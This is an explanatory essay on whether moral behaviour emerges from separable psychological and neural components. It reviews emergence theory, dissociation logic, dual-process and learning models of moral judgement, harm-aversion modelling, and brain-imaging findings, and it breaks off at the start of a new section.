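# Is Moral Behaviour an Emergent Property That Can Be Disrupted by Altering Its Components?

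## What it means for moral behaviour to be emergent

An emergent property is a property of a whole that depends on the parts and their arrangement but that no part has alone. A cup of water is fluid and transparent, though no single molecule in it is. Moral behaviour is what a person does where others' welfare, fairness or honesty is at stake, such as returning a lost wallet or refusing to hurt someone for money. Calling it emergent means that it arises from lower-level mechanisms that are not moral by themselves, such as distress at another's pain, the ability to work out what someone intends and the ability to hold back an impulse. It also means that altering one of these mechanisms changes the moral behaviour or makes it disappear.

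Much of social neuroscience takes the claim about origins as a working assumption. Dore (2014), for instance, explains morality, altruism, persuasion and romantic love as emerging from interactions among a few core systems. The claim about change requires more, because a mechanism can contribute to moral behaviour and still be dispensable if other parts of the system take over when it fails. Because of this compensation, unchanged conduct after an injury does not prove that the injured mechanism played no part in moral behaviour.

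### Knowing, judging and acting

Moral knowledge is an understanding of which acts count as right or wrong. A moral judgement is a verdict that some act, person or outcome is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Moral motivation is the pull to act on such a verdict, and a moral disposition is a lasting tendency to judge, feel and act morally across situations. Someone who finds a wallet may know the rule against keeping it, judge that it ought to go back, feel little pull to return it, and keep it. Whether the finder is a dishonest person depends on how they act in other situations, such as when they find another wallet, file a tax return or make a promise.

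Moral judgement and moral behaviour don't always go together. May, Workman and colleagues point out in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* that many people lie, cheat and steal, then feel guilty because they believe such acts are wrong. Brain injury can also separate judgement from behaviour. Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low on the inner face of the frontal lobes, generally give normal answers about what somebody in a hypothetical dilemma should do, yet struggle to decide what to do themselves. Such a patient might recognise that gory injuries are an impolite subject at dinner but be unable to work out whether that rules out a funny story about a hike. People can also behave well out of habit or fear of getting caught, without making a moral judgement.

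A change in one of these layers is therefore weak evidence about the others. This matters because a large share of the experiments measure judgement, which researchers can collect by giving someone in a scanner a story and a question. The review *Intelligence and Moral Development* includes a model that divides morality slightly differently, into reasoning, motivation, character and sensitivity. Sensitivity is the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue. A person who fails to notice will behave badly even if their knowledge and reasoning are intact.

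Young and Dungan (2012), in *Where in the brain is morality*, treat their question as purely descriptive and decline to rank patients' judgements below anyone else's. In this sense, a disrupted judgement is one that departs from the usual pattern, and whether it is worse is a question for ethics.

### Weak and strong emergence

Traffic is a convenient example of emergence because experimenters can change its parts directly. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) spaced 21 or 22 cars evenly around a single-lane ring 260 metres long and told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. The ring had no junctions, bottlenecks or lane changes, but stop-and-go waves formed in every run because small variations in speed grew as drivers reacted to one another. The researchers then held one car near the average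 speed of the traffic, slowing it further only when safety required, and the waves died away. Fuel consumption fell by up to 40% and throughput rose by up to 15%. The method does not require a computer, since a trained human driver did the smoothing in one of the three experiments. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, got a similar effect on a motorway near Nashville, where one vehicle driving differently in one of four lanes evened out the speeds of the vehicles around it.

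The traffic jam consisted of the spacing and reactions of all the cars, and the controlled car dissolved it through its place among them. Likewise, a brain area whose alteration changes moral behaviour may be one part of a larger system, no more the seat of morality than the other parts.

A property of a whole is weakly emergent when it depends on how the parts are organised, and the parts and their organisation can in principle explain it. A traffic jam is weakly emergent in this sense. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau adds that the explanation must be complex, in the extreme case a simulation of every part's behaviour, step by step. If a short derivation is enough, the property is merely "resultant". The shape of a circle is resultant because, although no point on it has a shape, anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance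 from a centre can deduce the circle.

A strongly emergent property has causal powers that the parts and their organisation do not fix. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers 2002) distinguishes weak from strong emergence by whether the higher-level facts can be deduced. Facts about a weakly emergent phenomenon are surprising but follow from the lower-level facts, while facts about a strongly emergent one do not follow even in principle. On Bedau's account nothing can be both weakly and strongly emergent, whereas Chalmers expects strongly emergent things to count as weakly emergent too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* instead distinguishes the two by their relation to physicalism, the thesis that fundamental physical phenomena wholly constitute and determine everything in nature. Weak emergence is consistent with physicalism and strong emergence is not.

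Few people argue that morality in particular is strongly emergent. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, and that the remaining high-level facts would follow from the physical facts together with the facts about consciousness. On that view, moral behaviour could be strongly emergent only to the extent that it depends on conscious experience. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues for a strongly emergent kind of free will, which is closer to morality because many people tie moral responsibility to free choice. Bedau objects to all such proposals on the grounds that strong emergence plays no role in contemporary science.

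If moral behaviour is weakly emergent, we should expect that altering its parts can disrupt it. On this view, the parts and their organisation fix the property, so it can change only if they do, and some changes to them must affect it, or they would not be what sustains it. But different arrangements of parts can often produce the same high-level property, which philosophers call multiple realisability. For example, replacing one ordinary driver with another does not end a traffic jam. So weak emergence implies that some alterations will disrupt moral behaviour and others will not, without specifying which. Disruption does not rule out strong emergence either, because its defenders also hold that the higher-level property depends on its physical base.

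### Components and separability

A component of morality is a psychological process or brain system that contributes to moral behaviour and could in principle change by itself. Two that recur in the literature are mentalising and harm aversion. Mentalising is working out what other people believe, want and intend. Harm aversion is the tendency to give something up to avoid hurting another person. Components are separable when one can change while the others work much as before.

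The psychologist Saul Sternberg turned this idea into a test. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001), two processes A and B count as distinct modules if and only if each can change without the other. The evidence comes from two factors, F and G, usually things that an experimenter varies. Changing F must alter A and leave B unchanged, and changing G must alter B and leave A unchanged. Both conditions must hold across the whole relevant range of F and G.

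The difficulty is that nobody observes a process directly. Researchers observe a measure, and a measure may be pure, reflecting one process, or composite, reflecting several. Moral verdicts are almost always composite. With a composite measure *M* a researcher also needs a rule for how the contributions combine. The simplest is addition:

*M* = *u*(F) + *v*(G)

Here *u* is what A contributes and *v* is what B contributes. Moving F from level 1 to level 2 should then change *M* by *u*(F₂) − *u*(F₁), whatever the level of G. For example, if blame were the sum of a response to the outcome and a response to the intention, making the outcome fatal should add the same amount of blame to an accident as to a deliberate act. If it adds more to one than to the other, either the two processes are not separate or addition is the wrong rule, and we cannot tell which from the blame ratings alone.

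### Four pictures of morality and what each predicts

If a researcher alters one part of a person's mind or brain, the expected effect on moral behaviour depends on how morality is built. There are four broad possibilities.

The mind might contain a dedicated moral faculty. If so, damage to that faculty should impair moral behaviour across the board and leave the rest of the mind working. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) model such a faculty on the capacity for language, and ask whether some forms of brain damage disrupt moral competence but spare other forms of reasoning. Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues (2013), in *The neurobiology of moral sense*, come close to this view when they propose that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may be the main integrating centre of an innate morality. Some support comes from a logic puzzle, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality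 and Cognitive Science*, in which people look for violations of a rule. They make predictable mistakes with abstract rules about numbers and colours, and fewer with a rule such as a minimum drinking age. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby read this as a sign of an evolved specialisation. The support for a moral faculty is modest, because detecting violations of a rule is very different from following it.

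A dedicated moral faculty could be one system or several, and *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* describes the dispute between these views. One camp posits a single system that computes wrongness for every kind of offence. The other posits a separate system for each kind, for instance harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The second view predicts that a person could lose the sense that cheating is wrong but keep the sense that violence is wrong.

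A second possibility is that morality draws on separable general-purpose components. Young and Dungan favour this view because they found no brain system that supports only moral thinking. If they are right, losing one component should impair some moral judgements more than others. Someone who can no longer mentalise, for example, should have trouble judging accidents, where the verdict depends mainly on what the agent believed, but do much better with a plain case of theft.

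That sounds a lot like the plural version of the moral faculty, but researchers can tell the two apart by looking outside morality. A general-purpose component does other work, so its loss should affect that work too. According to May and colleagues, the patients with ventromedial damage have weak emotional responses when they make many kinds of decisions, including how to win points in a card game and where to eat dinner. Researchers can also make this comparison in healthy people. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* compares moral choices, such as whether killing is worse than stealing, with perceptual ones, such as whether a motorbike is larger than a mountain bike, to find out how much neural machinery they share.

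Morality might also be a whole that cannot be separated into parts. This possibility is modelled on an old result on rats by the psychologist Karl Lashley, which the philosopher Martin Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation*. Rats lose the habit of telling bright from dark only when one visual area of the cortex is injured, but they lose the habit of running a maze when any area of equal size is destroyed. If moral behaviour resembled the maze habit, damage anywhere in the cortex would impair it diffusely, and the size of the lesion would matter more than its location.

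Finally, there may be no unified moral disposition to disrupt. "Moral" could be a label for many habits and skills that help otherwise selfish individuals live together but have nothing else in common. If so, a drug that made people more generous with money would give us no reason to expect them to become more honest or gentler. This view is compatible with the idea that moral behaviour is built from general-purpose components, but the two lead to different predictions. If the components are real and stable, changing one should affect every moral task that relies on it, and in a consistent direction.

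### Single and double dissociation

Evidence about separability often takes the form of a dissociation. In a single dissociation, damage or some other change impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, each of two changes impairs the ability that the other spares. The table illustrates this with two imaginary patients and two moral tasks.

| Pattern | Weighs intentions when judging accidents | Refuses to hurt a stranger for money | Usual interpretation |
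|---|---|---|---|
| Single dissociation | Patient A: impaired | Patient A: normal | Two processes, or one process and two tasks of unequal difficulty |
| Double dissociation | Patient A: impaired; Patient B: normal | Patient A: normal; Patient B: impaired | At least partly separate processes |
| No dissociation | Both impaired | Both impaired | One shared process, or damage wide enough to reach two |

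In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained why a single dissociation is weak evidence. Damage to the temporal lobes might impair vision and spare touch only because the visual task is more vulnerable. In Lashley's rats, damage to more than 15% of the cortex, in any place, seriously disturbed performance in a complex maze, while performance in a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as half. This is a single dissociation in an ability that Lashley thought belonged to the entire cortex. A second patient with a lesion elsewhere and the reverse pattern rules out difficulty as the explanation, because the same task cannot be both the harder and the easier one.

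Teuber overstated the case when he called a double dissociation "conclusive proof". Davies argues that we infer separate modules from a double dissociation by inference to the best explanation, as in the rest of science. Computer models of cognition have since widened the range of alternative explanations.

The inference also assumes that a brain injury can remove or impair components but not add new ones, so that the undamaged parts work roughly as before, and that everyone's mind had the same basic layout before the injury. Even if both assumptions hold, a patient may compensate for the damage and reach a normal score by using intact abilities in an unusual way. For example, someone who no longer feels reluctance at the thought of hurting a person might still recite the rule against it and look unimpaired on a questionnaire. The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza argued that a group's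 average score means nothing unless every patient in the group has the same damage in all the respects that matter to the theory.

### The main brain areas

Six areas come up again and again in research on morality.

- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low on the inner face of the frontal lobes, helps people to value options and to bring feelings into a decision.
- The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), on the outer upper part of the frontal lobes, supports deliberate control and rule-following.
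- The temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, supports mentalising.
- The amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, contributes to reactions to threat, to emotion and to learning from others' distress.
- The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of each hemisphere towards the front, may monitor conflict between competing responses.
- The insula, in the fold between the temporal lobe and the lobes above it, takes part in empathy and in reactions to disgust and unequal treatment.

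According to the review *How does morality work in the brain*, some of these areas have repeatedly been found indispensable to moral judgement, but none is uniquely related to morality. The functions assigned to these areas are also more approximate than a list suggests. For example, some researchers think the TPJ handles something more basic than mentalising, such as attention to unexpected events. Young and Dungan disagree, partly because higher-resolution imaging found a small but reliable distance between the peaks of activity for the two functions.

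### The standard tasks

The best-known tasks are sacrificial dilemmas, imagined cases in which harming one person would save several. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and participants say whether it is acceptable to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept the diversion and reject the push, though both kill one person to save five. Approving the harm that saves more people is called the utilitarian response, whatever the motive. May and colleagues cite evidence that some people with no special concern for the greater good approve the push because pushing does not much bother them.

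Other stories separate intention from outcome. In an attempted harm, the agent means to hurt someone and fails, for example by putting a harmless powder she believes is poison into a friend's coffee. In an accidental harm, she believes the powder is sugar, but it is poison and kills the friend. How severely participants judge each case shows how much weight they give to the agent's mental state relative to the outcome.

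Both families measure judgement, while economic games measure choices with real stakes. Greene and Young (2020) review both philosophical and economic dilemmas. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to another player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. Fear of refusal may therefore explain a generous offer in the ultimatum game, but it cannot explain one in the dictator game. A player who refuses a low offer gives up money to punish unfairness.

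In the closest laboratory measure of harm aversion, participants choose repeatedly between a larger payment with more electric shocks and a smaller payment with fewer. Sometimes the participant receives the shocks and sometimes a stranger does. The money participants give up to prevent each shock shows how strongly they want to avoid the harm, and comparing the amounts for the stranger's shocks and their own separates concern for another person from a general dislike of shocks. The stakes are small and the stranger is usually anonymous, so the task covers only a narrow range of conduct, but it does measure conduct, since participants who only want to appear decent must give up money to do so.

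## Which components theories of morality propose

A theory of the components of morality should specify what information each component uses, what it does with that information, and what would go wrong in someone who lost only that component. The best-known theories vary considerably in how well they do this. Most describe moral judgement, and only a few also explain how a person comes to act.

### From noticing a problem to acting on it

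The division of morality into sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character is most closely associated with the psychologist James Rest, who concluded in the 1980s that people need all four to behave morally. Someone who finds a lost wallet, for example, could fail at any of them.

- Moral sensitivity takes in the situation and works out who might be affected and how. Without it, the finder sees free money and never thinks of the owner.
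- Moral judgement takes that interpretation and settles which option is right. Without it, the finder realises that the owner will suffer but cannot work out what to do about it.
- Moral motivation ranks the verdict against everything else the person wants. Without it, the finder keeps the wallet despite knowing better.
- Moral character is the persistence and self-control that carry a decision through. Without it, the finder sincerely means to return the wallet and never gets round to it.

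In every case the owner bears the loss, so we cannot tell from the behaviour alone which process failed. Rest's scheme also explains why moral behaviour might be easily disrupted even in people whose moral knowledge is robust. But Rest defined the processes by what they do, which leaves open whether each has its own mechanism. Distress at someone else's loss, for example, might both alert the finder to the problem and move them to fix it.

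### Moral grammar and moral foundations

Rest treats judgement as one step. The legal scholar John Mikhail divides it into parts, using Noam Chomsky's linguistics as a model. In Chomsky's theory, people are born with the basic structure of grammar, and their surroundings determine which language they speak. By analogy, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the capacity for moral judgement and some limits on its content are innate, and culture selects among the moralities those limits allow.

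In Mikhail's account, the mind turns a description of an event into a structure of causes and goals, then applies rules to that structure. In the footbridge case, the push puts the man's body on the track, which stops the trolley and saves five people. What happens to him is part of the causal chain that saves them, so harming him is a means. In the switch case, pulling the lever diverts the trolley, which saves the five, and the death on the side track is a side effect. The psychologist Fiery Cushman adopts this scheme and reports that people judge a harm more severely when it is a means (Cushman, 2013). A rule that forbids harm as a means but sometimes tolerates it as a side effect would distinguish the two cases.

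Someone who could no longer build such structures should still count lives and recoil from violence, but should stop distinguishing means from side effects. Someone who kept the structures and lost the rules should describe both cases accurately but have no view about which is worse. The rule is probably incomplete, because people also condemn an act more when the agent applies bodily force to the victim, which the distinction between means and side effects doesn't cover.

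The psychologist Jonathan Haidt divides morality by subject matter, into foundations such as harm, justice and purity. He argues that people react quickly and intuitively to an offence against one of them and find reasons afterwards. Some of his evidence comes from responses to a story about a brother and sister who have sex and take extraordinary precautions against pregnancy. Participants condemned the pair and cited the risk of birth defects. When the researchers reminded them that the story excluded that risk, they still condemned the pair, and some said they didn't know why it was wrong.

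If Haidt is right, damage to a person's reasoning should change how they defend their verdicts but leave most of the verdicts unchanged. The loss of a single foundation, and of the verdicts that depend on it, would be hard to detect, because Haidt also thinks that industrialised Western cultures rely almost entirely on harm and justice. A Western patient who is indifferent to purity may have been indifferent before the injury. Few researchers now hold the extreme view that reasoning does nothing, and Haidt has softened his own position. According to the encyclopedia, the dominant view is a hybrid in which people reach many verdicts instantly but can reason their way to new ones.

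### Greene's dual-process theory

The most influential hybrid is the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which proposes that two processes can compete. An automatic emotional process responds to the thought of harming someone up close and inclines people to refuse. A slower, controlled process compares the number of lives at stake and inclines them to approve. In the switch case the emotional response is weak, so the comparison usually prevails. In the footbridge case the response is strong, and most people refuse. Greene (2004) speculated that the long philosophical dispute over utilitarianism reflects this tension between subsystems of the brain.

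The theory predicts that people whose emotional response has weakened will approve the push more often, as some patients with ventromedial damage do. It also predicts that people whose controlled process is busy with something else will approve it less often, or take longer to approve it.

Cushman accepts that there are two processes but argues that the labels "emotional" and "cognitive" do not fit them. Knowing that five is more than one does not motivate people to act unless they also care whether the five survive, so the controlled process must involve feeling. The aversion to pushing also requires a lot of information processing, because it depends on whether the victim is used as a means and whether the agent uses force. He notes that the theory's proponents regard the labels as an imperfect placeholder.

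### Learned action values and predicted outcomes

Cushman's replacement distinguishes two ways of assigning value, which he takes from research on learning. One attaches value directly to actions. Its input is a history of rewards and punishments, from which it keeps a running estimate of how well each action has turned out:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the estimate moves. If the estimate for pressing a lever is 1.3, the next reward is 2.0 and α is 0.3, the estimate rises to 1.51. An action can also gain value by leading to another action that already has some, so a long sequence can become attractive one step at a time. This is called model-free learning, because the learner needs no model of what causes what. In model-based learning, the learner uses a causal map to predict what each option would bring about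 and picks the one with the best results.

An experiment on rats separates the value of an action from the value of its outcome. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds the rat until it loses interest in food and puts the rat back in the apparatus. Under some conditions the rat resumes pressing, because the action has kept its value even though the food has lost its value. Under others it does not press, as if it had worked out that the lever only brings food it no longer wants.

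Humans similarly recoil from acts they know are harmless. In one experiment that Cushman describes, participants performed pretend harms such as shooting a person with a fake gun. Their peripheral blood vessels constricted more than when they watched somebody else do the same thing or made matching harmless movements. This constriction is a sign of aversion, and since nobody expected an injury, participants seem to have been averse to the action itself. In related studies, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife tended to reject sacrificing one person to save several, even when the tasks were two years apart. Being upset at the sight of an injury predicted those judgments weakly or not at all.

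A person who lost the learned action values should therefore have few qualms about pushing the man if it would save more lives. A person who lost the ability to predict outcomes should rigidly follow a rule such as telling the truth, even when doing so plainly hurts people and helps nobody, much as the sated rat keeps pressing its lever.

These two components are only partly separable. People acquire some action values from their causal map, for instance when they learn what a rejected option would have brought them. These values in turn seem to help determine which rules a person holds in mind at a given moment. Losing one system early should therefore distort the other's development. In *Models of morality* (2013), the neuroscientist Molly Crockett adds a third, Pavlovian system that responds reflexively to rewards and punishments.

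Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, tested the distinction between model-free and model-based learning using electric shocks. Participants chose between two images, each of which led to one coloured zone about 70% of the time and to another about 30% of the time. A second choice, made in the zone they reached, led to a shock or no shock, for themselves in some blocks and for a stranger in others. The two kinds of learner respond differently when an unlikely transition ends in a shock. A model-free learner avoids the image that came before the shock, while a model-based learner chooses it again because it usually leads away from the zone where the shock happened.

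The 36 people in the final analysis used both model-based and model-free learning. But after a shock they switched images more often when the stranger was the victim, whichever kind of transition had come before. The researchers summarised the balance between the two kinds of learning as a weight, ω, which is higher for more model-based learners. It was 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. This supports the idea that both systems contribute to avoiding harm, but the difference is modest, and learning which arbitrary picture precedes a shock is very different from learning that hitting people is wrong.

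### Does the evidence support two processes?

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that the usual experiments cannot test Greene's theory. Researchers label approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian" and refusal "deontological" (based on duty), then assume that the label identifies the process that produced the answer. This inference is valid only if people use no other process, each process always favours the same answer, and neither process ever makes a mistake. Suppose half of the participants approve of diverting the trolley. Researchers would usually conclude that half of the participants reasoned about consequences and the other half followed a duty. But the same split would appear if everyone answered at random, or if everyone weighed the consequences and got it wrong half the time.

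The predictions about speed and effort have also fared poorly. Greene's early finding that people are slow to approve of up-close harm depended on a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved, and it disappeared when other researchers excluded those dilemmas. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an instant answer and then a considered one. In about 74% of cases both answers were utilitarian, and in only about 11% did people change from refusal to approval, so most utilitarian answers did not come from slowly correcting a first response.

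The results for mental effort are mixed. Greene and colleagues had participants read dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed only the utilitarian answers, as the theory predicts, but did not make them rarer. In a later experiment with over 1,400 participants, neither an extra task nor time pressure changed how often people approved the harm.

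Quinlan and Cohen prefer psychological value theory, which Cohen helped to develop and which proposes a single process. People perceive the value of each option imprecisely and gather evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, so choices between options of similar value are slow and inconsistent. The theory treats reluctance to push the man as a bias towards inaction, which it explains by the harm of killing the wrong person. Quinlan and Cohen report that the model accounts for over 90% of the variance in people's choices and response times. The theory includes no separate emotional process that could be lost, but an injury or a drug might still alter the values, the imprecision or the bias.

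Defenders of the dual-process theory can answer some of these criticisms. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) argue that a single process cannot explain why some patients lose one kind of response and keep the other, or why healthy people feel torn. Defenders can also point out that the theory does not require error-free reasoning. If the emotional process favours refusal on average, random mistakes will obscure the difference between groups of people but not reverse it. Quinlan and Cohen concede that the theory's proponents describe the two processes with more nuance than the measurements allow.

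A method called process dissociation avoids labelling single answers. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied it in 2013 to two sets of dilemmas, one in which the harm produces the better outcome overall and one in which it does not. Suppose people decide by consequences with probability *U*, and when they do not, an aversion to harm makes them refuse with probability *D*. Then

P(refuse, when harm does not pay) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

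P(refuse, when harm pays) = (1 − *U*)*D*

*U* is the difference between the two refusal rates. If a group refuses 90% of the time when the harm does not lead to a better outcome and 60% of the time when it does, *U* is 0.3 and *D* is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered *U* and left *D* unchanged, which looks like a single dissociation. *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* accepts that this fits the dual-process theory, but notes that data on choices alone reveal little about the process that produced them. Quinlan and Cohen object that the equations leave no room for error, so someone who weighs the consequences carelessly gets the same low *U* as someone who ignores them.

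The rival theory's bias towards inaction also needs an explanation. If it comes from an aversion to harmful acts that people can lose while their other values stay the same, it is very close to the emotional process. Quinlan and Cohen ask what result every defender would accept as a refutation. One candidate is a group with blunted emotions and intact reasoning that refuses to push *more* often than other people do. Quinlan and Cohen's critique most weakens the claims about speed and the practice of inferring a process from an answer. It does less to weaken the claim that matters for disruption, which is that an aversion to harming and a concern for outcomes are separate influences on judgement.

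They similarly complain that Cushman's theory does not specify when each system operates or how the systems' outputs combine. Lockwood's ω is an attempt at a rule for this, although it covers only learning about shocks.

### Harm aversion as a single number

One model of moral behaviour is precise enough for us to calculate the effect of changing a component. It comes from the task in which people trade money for themselves against electric shocks, which Crockett and others developed in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, write the value of choosing the more harmful option as

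*V* = (1 − κ) × Δ*m* − κ × Δ*s*

Here Δ*m* is the extra money the option brings, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the person's harm aversion. At κ = 0, a person accepts any number of shocks to gain money. As κ approaches 1, the person refuses to add a single shock even for a huge sum. The model predicts that the person accepts the option when *V* is above zero and refuses it when *V* is below zero.

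Suppose someone offers a participant 10 units of money if a stranger receives 5 more shocks. The table shows the result for five people who differ only in κ. *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* assigned κ values of 0.2 and 0.8 to a simulated antisocial peer and a simulated prosocial peer, respectively.

| κ | Weighted money | Weighted shocks | *V* | Choice | Lowest acceptable price per shock |
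|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 1.0 | +7.0 | Accept | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | +2.5 | Accept | 1.00 |
| 0.667 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 | Indifferent | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Refuse | 2.33 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | Refuse | 4.00 |

The indifference point is Δ*m* ÷ (Δ*m* + Δ*s*), here 10 ÷ 15. A person whose κ moved from 0.7 to 0.5 would switch from sparing the stranger to hurting them for money. That person would still see the offer, count the shocks correctly, do the same arithmetic and know that hurting people is wrong. Only the weight on the shocks relative to the money would change.

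The same change would go undetected if an experimenter tested only an offer of 10 units for a single shock. The indifference point for that offer would be about 0.91, and the person would accept it both before and after the change.

Real choices are noisier than the table suggests, and the model turns *V* into a probability of accepting:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β*V*))

The parameter β measures how consistently a person follows their own values. At β = 1, the person with κ = 0.5 accepts the offer 92% of the time, while the person with κ = 0.7 still accepts it 38% of the time. Researchers therefore need many choices from each person to estimate κ.

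In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) fitted a version of the model with another parameter, λ, to 172 choices per person. This parameter represents loss aversion and multiplies changes for the worse (added shocks or lost money). With λ = 2, the person with κ = 0.5 values the original offer at 5 − 5 = 0 and is indifferent. With any higher λ, they refuse it. Someone might therefore refuse because they dislike losses, without any special concern about harm.

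The researchers could tell loss aversion (λ) apart from κ because on some trials participants had to pay to remove shocks. For example, someone with κ = 0.7 might be able to pay 10 units to remove 5 shocks. At λ = 1 the value of paying is −3 + 3.5 = +0.5, so the person pays. At λ = 2 it is −6 + 3.5 = −2.5, so the person keeps the money. Loss aversion makes people stick with what they already have, so it increases harm on these trials and reduces it on the others, whereas a higher κ reduces harm on both.

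The fitted model correctly predicted about 85% of choices. In one experiment, participants on placebo valued avoiding a shock to themselves at 35p and a shock to a stranger at 44p. The parameters seem separable in practice, since a drug that raised κ did not change pain thresholds or λ.

κ is less clearly a component of the mind. Yu and colleagues describe it as an exchange rate between money and pain. A high rate could mean that people give a stranger's pain more weight, or that they value money less when they earn it by hurting somebody. Their brain-imaging evidence favours the second explanation. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, participants' greater concern for the other person's pain than for their own disappeared when the choices involved losing money instead of gaining it. So κ summarises how several processes combine in a given situation, and a change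 in it does not identify which of them changed.

### Moral conduct as integration

Some theorists think the main thing to explain is how the components combine. Moll, Zahn and colleagues propose in *The neural basis of human moral cognition* that moral phenomena emerge when the brain binds together three components. The prefrontal cortex supplies knowledge of events and their contexts, such as how a funeral unfolds. The temporal lobes supply the meanings of social concepts, such as tactlessness. Circuits linking the cortex with deeper structures supply emotion and motivation. A man who lacked the first component might tell a joke at a funeral because he missed how the occasion differed from a party. If he lacked the second, he might not understand why anyone called the joke tactless. If he lacked the third, he might understand but not care.

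In Moll and colleagues' theory, unlike Greene's, emotion and knowledge form one representation and do not compete. An injury should therefore remove a component without releasing a rival process. They criticised Greene's account, as it stood in 2005, for making no predictions about brain lesions. They also found single-mechanism theories, including James Blair's proposal that a violence-inhibition mechanism fails in psychopathy, too narrow to easily explain the effects of damage elsewhere in the brain. Their own theory has the opposite weakness, because it draws on so much of the brain that many different injuries, with many different effects, would be consistent with it.

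The neuroscientists Chadd Funk and Michael Gazzaniga proposed in 2009 that many automatic circuits evaluate other people's actions and intentions in parallel. The circuits compete, the few that win cause a decision, and a separate interpretive process then makes up an explanation from whatever information is available. On this account, disabling a circuit that rarely wins should have almost no visible effect, while disabling one that often wins should let another circuit determine the response, so the person would behave differently but still be capable of moral responses. Damage to the interpretive process should impair people's explanations but not their conduct, so a patient's own account of their behaviour would be poor evidence about its causes.

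An older view treats the parts as even less independent. The nineteenth-century English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson saw the nervous system as a hierarchy in which each level represents what the levels below it represent, but in a more general and inclusive way. The highest mental functions are the most inclusive integration of sensing and moving. On this view, moral conduct integrates emotion, social understanding and concern for others, rather than being another part alongside them. Jackson also held that disease tends to undo the hierarchy from the top down. The most complex and least automatic behaviour is lost first, and simpler behaviour that the higher levels had suppressed appears. A patient might therefore behave callously or impulsively even though the disease has created no new callous impulse.

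Tests of single abilities might distinguish this view from the component theories. If a patient behaves badly because they have lost a component, such as mentalising, a test of that component should reveal the loss. If the patient instead has trouble integrating abilities, they might pass every test of a single ability and behave badly only when a situation requires several at once. The two views are still hard to distinguish, because if one brain region does much of the integrating, that region is also a component, and losing it could disrupt moral behaviour while leaving the abilities it integrates intact.

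## Brain imaging of moral judgement

If one brain system handled moral judgement and nothing else, it would be the obvious component to alter. Around 2000, neuroscientists began looking for one with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often about 3 millimetres across. Researchers compare the signal in each voxel during two tasks and treat a difference as a sign that one task uses that tissue more.

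### The search for a moral area

In the early experiments that Young and Dungan review, people in the scanner read moral statements such as "We break the law when necessary" and factual ones such as "Stones are made of water". Other participants read about violent crimes and about acts that only break social rules, such as licking a dirty toilet. Some researchers showed pictures of assaults and of dangerous animals, matched for emotional intensity. The moral material produced more activity in the vmPFC. Despite the matching, it also tended to increase activity in the amygdala, the TPJ and other areas that people use for emotion or mentalising in non-moral contexts.

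Young and Dungan conclude that moral judgement draws on regions almost everywhere in the brain, because it uses emotion, mentalising, causal reasoning, valuation and self-control, but that no specifically moral system has been found so far. A specifically moral area would have to respond only to moral judgements and to all of them, from assault to disloyalty. They also point out that moral judgement may not need a system of its own. People can judge the volume of a glass from its height and width without having a faculty for volume, and they might judge an act from its intention, cause and harm in the same way.

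Greene and Young warn that the "moral brain" could become the whole brain and so stop being a useful topic for neuroscience. They suggest studying the general systems that moral judgement relies on. In one experiment, for example, activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, a deep structure involved in reward, reflected both how many lives an action might save and how likely it was to save them. The same areas respond to the value of food and money. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) likewise concludes that the brain represents moral values in largely the same areas as other values.

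Overlap of this kind is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two separate neighbouring populations, one for money and one for morality, would look like a single shared area.

### Harm, dishonesty and disgust

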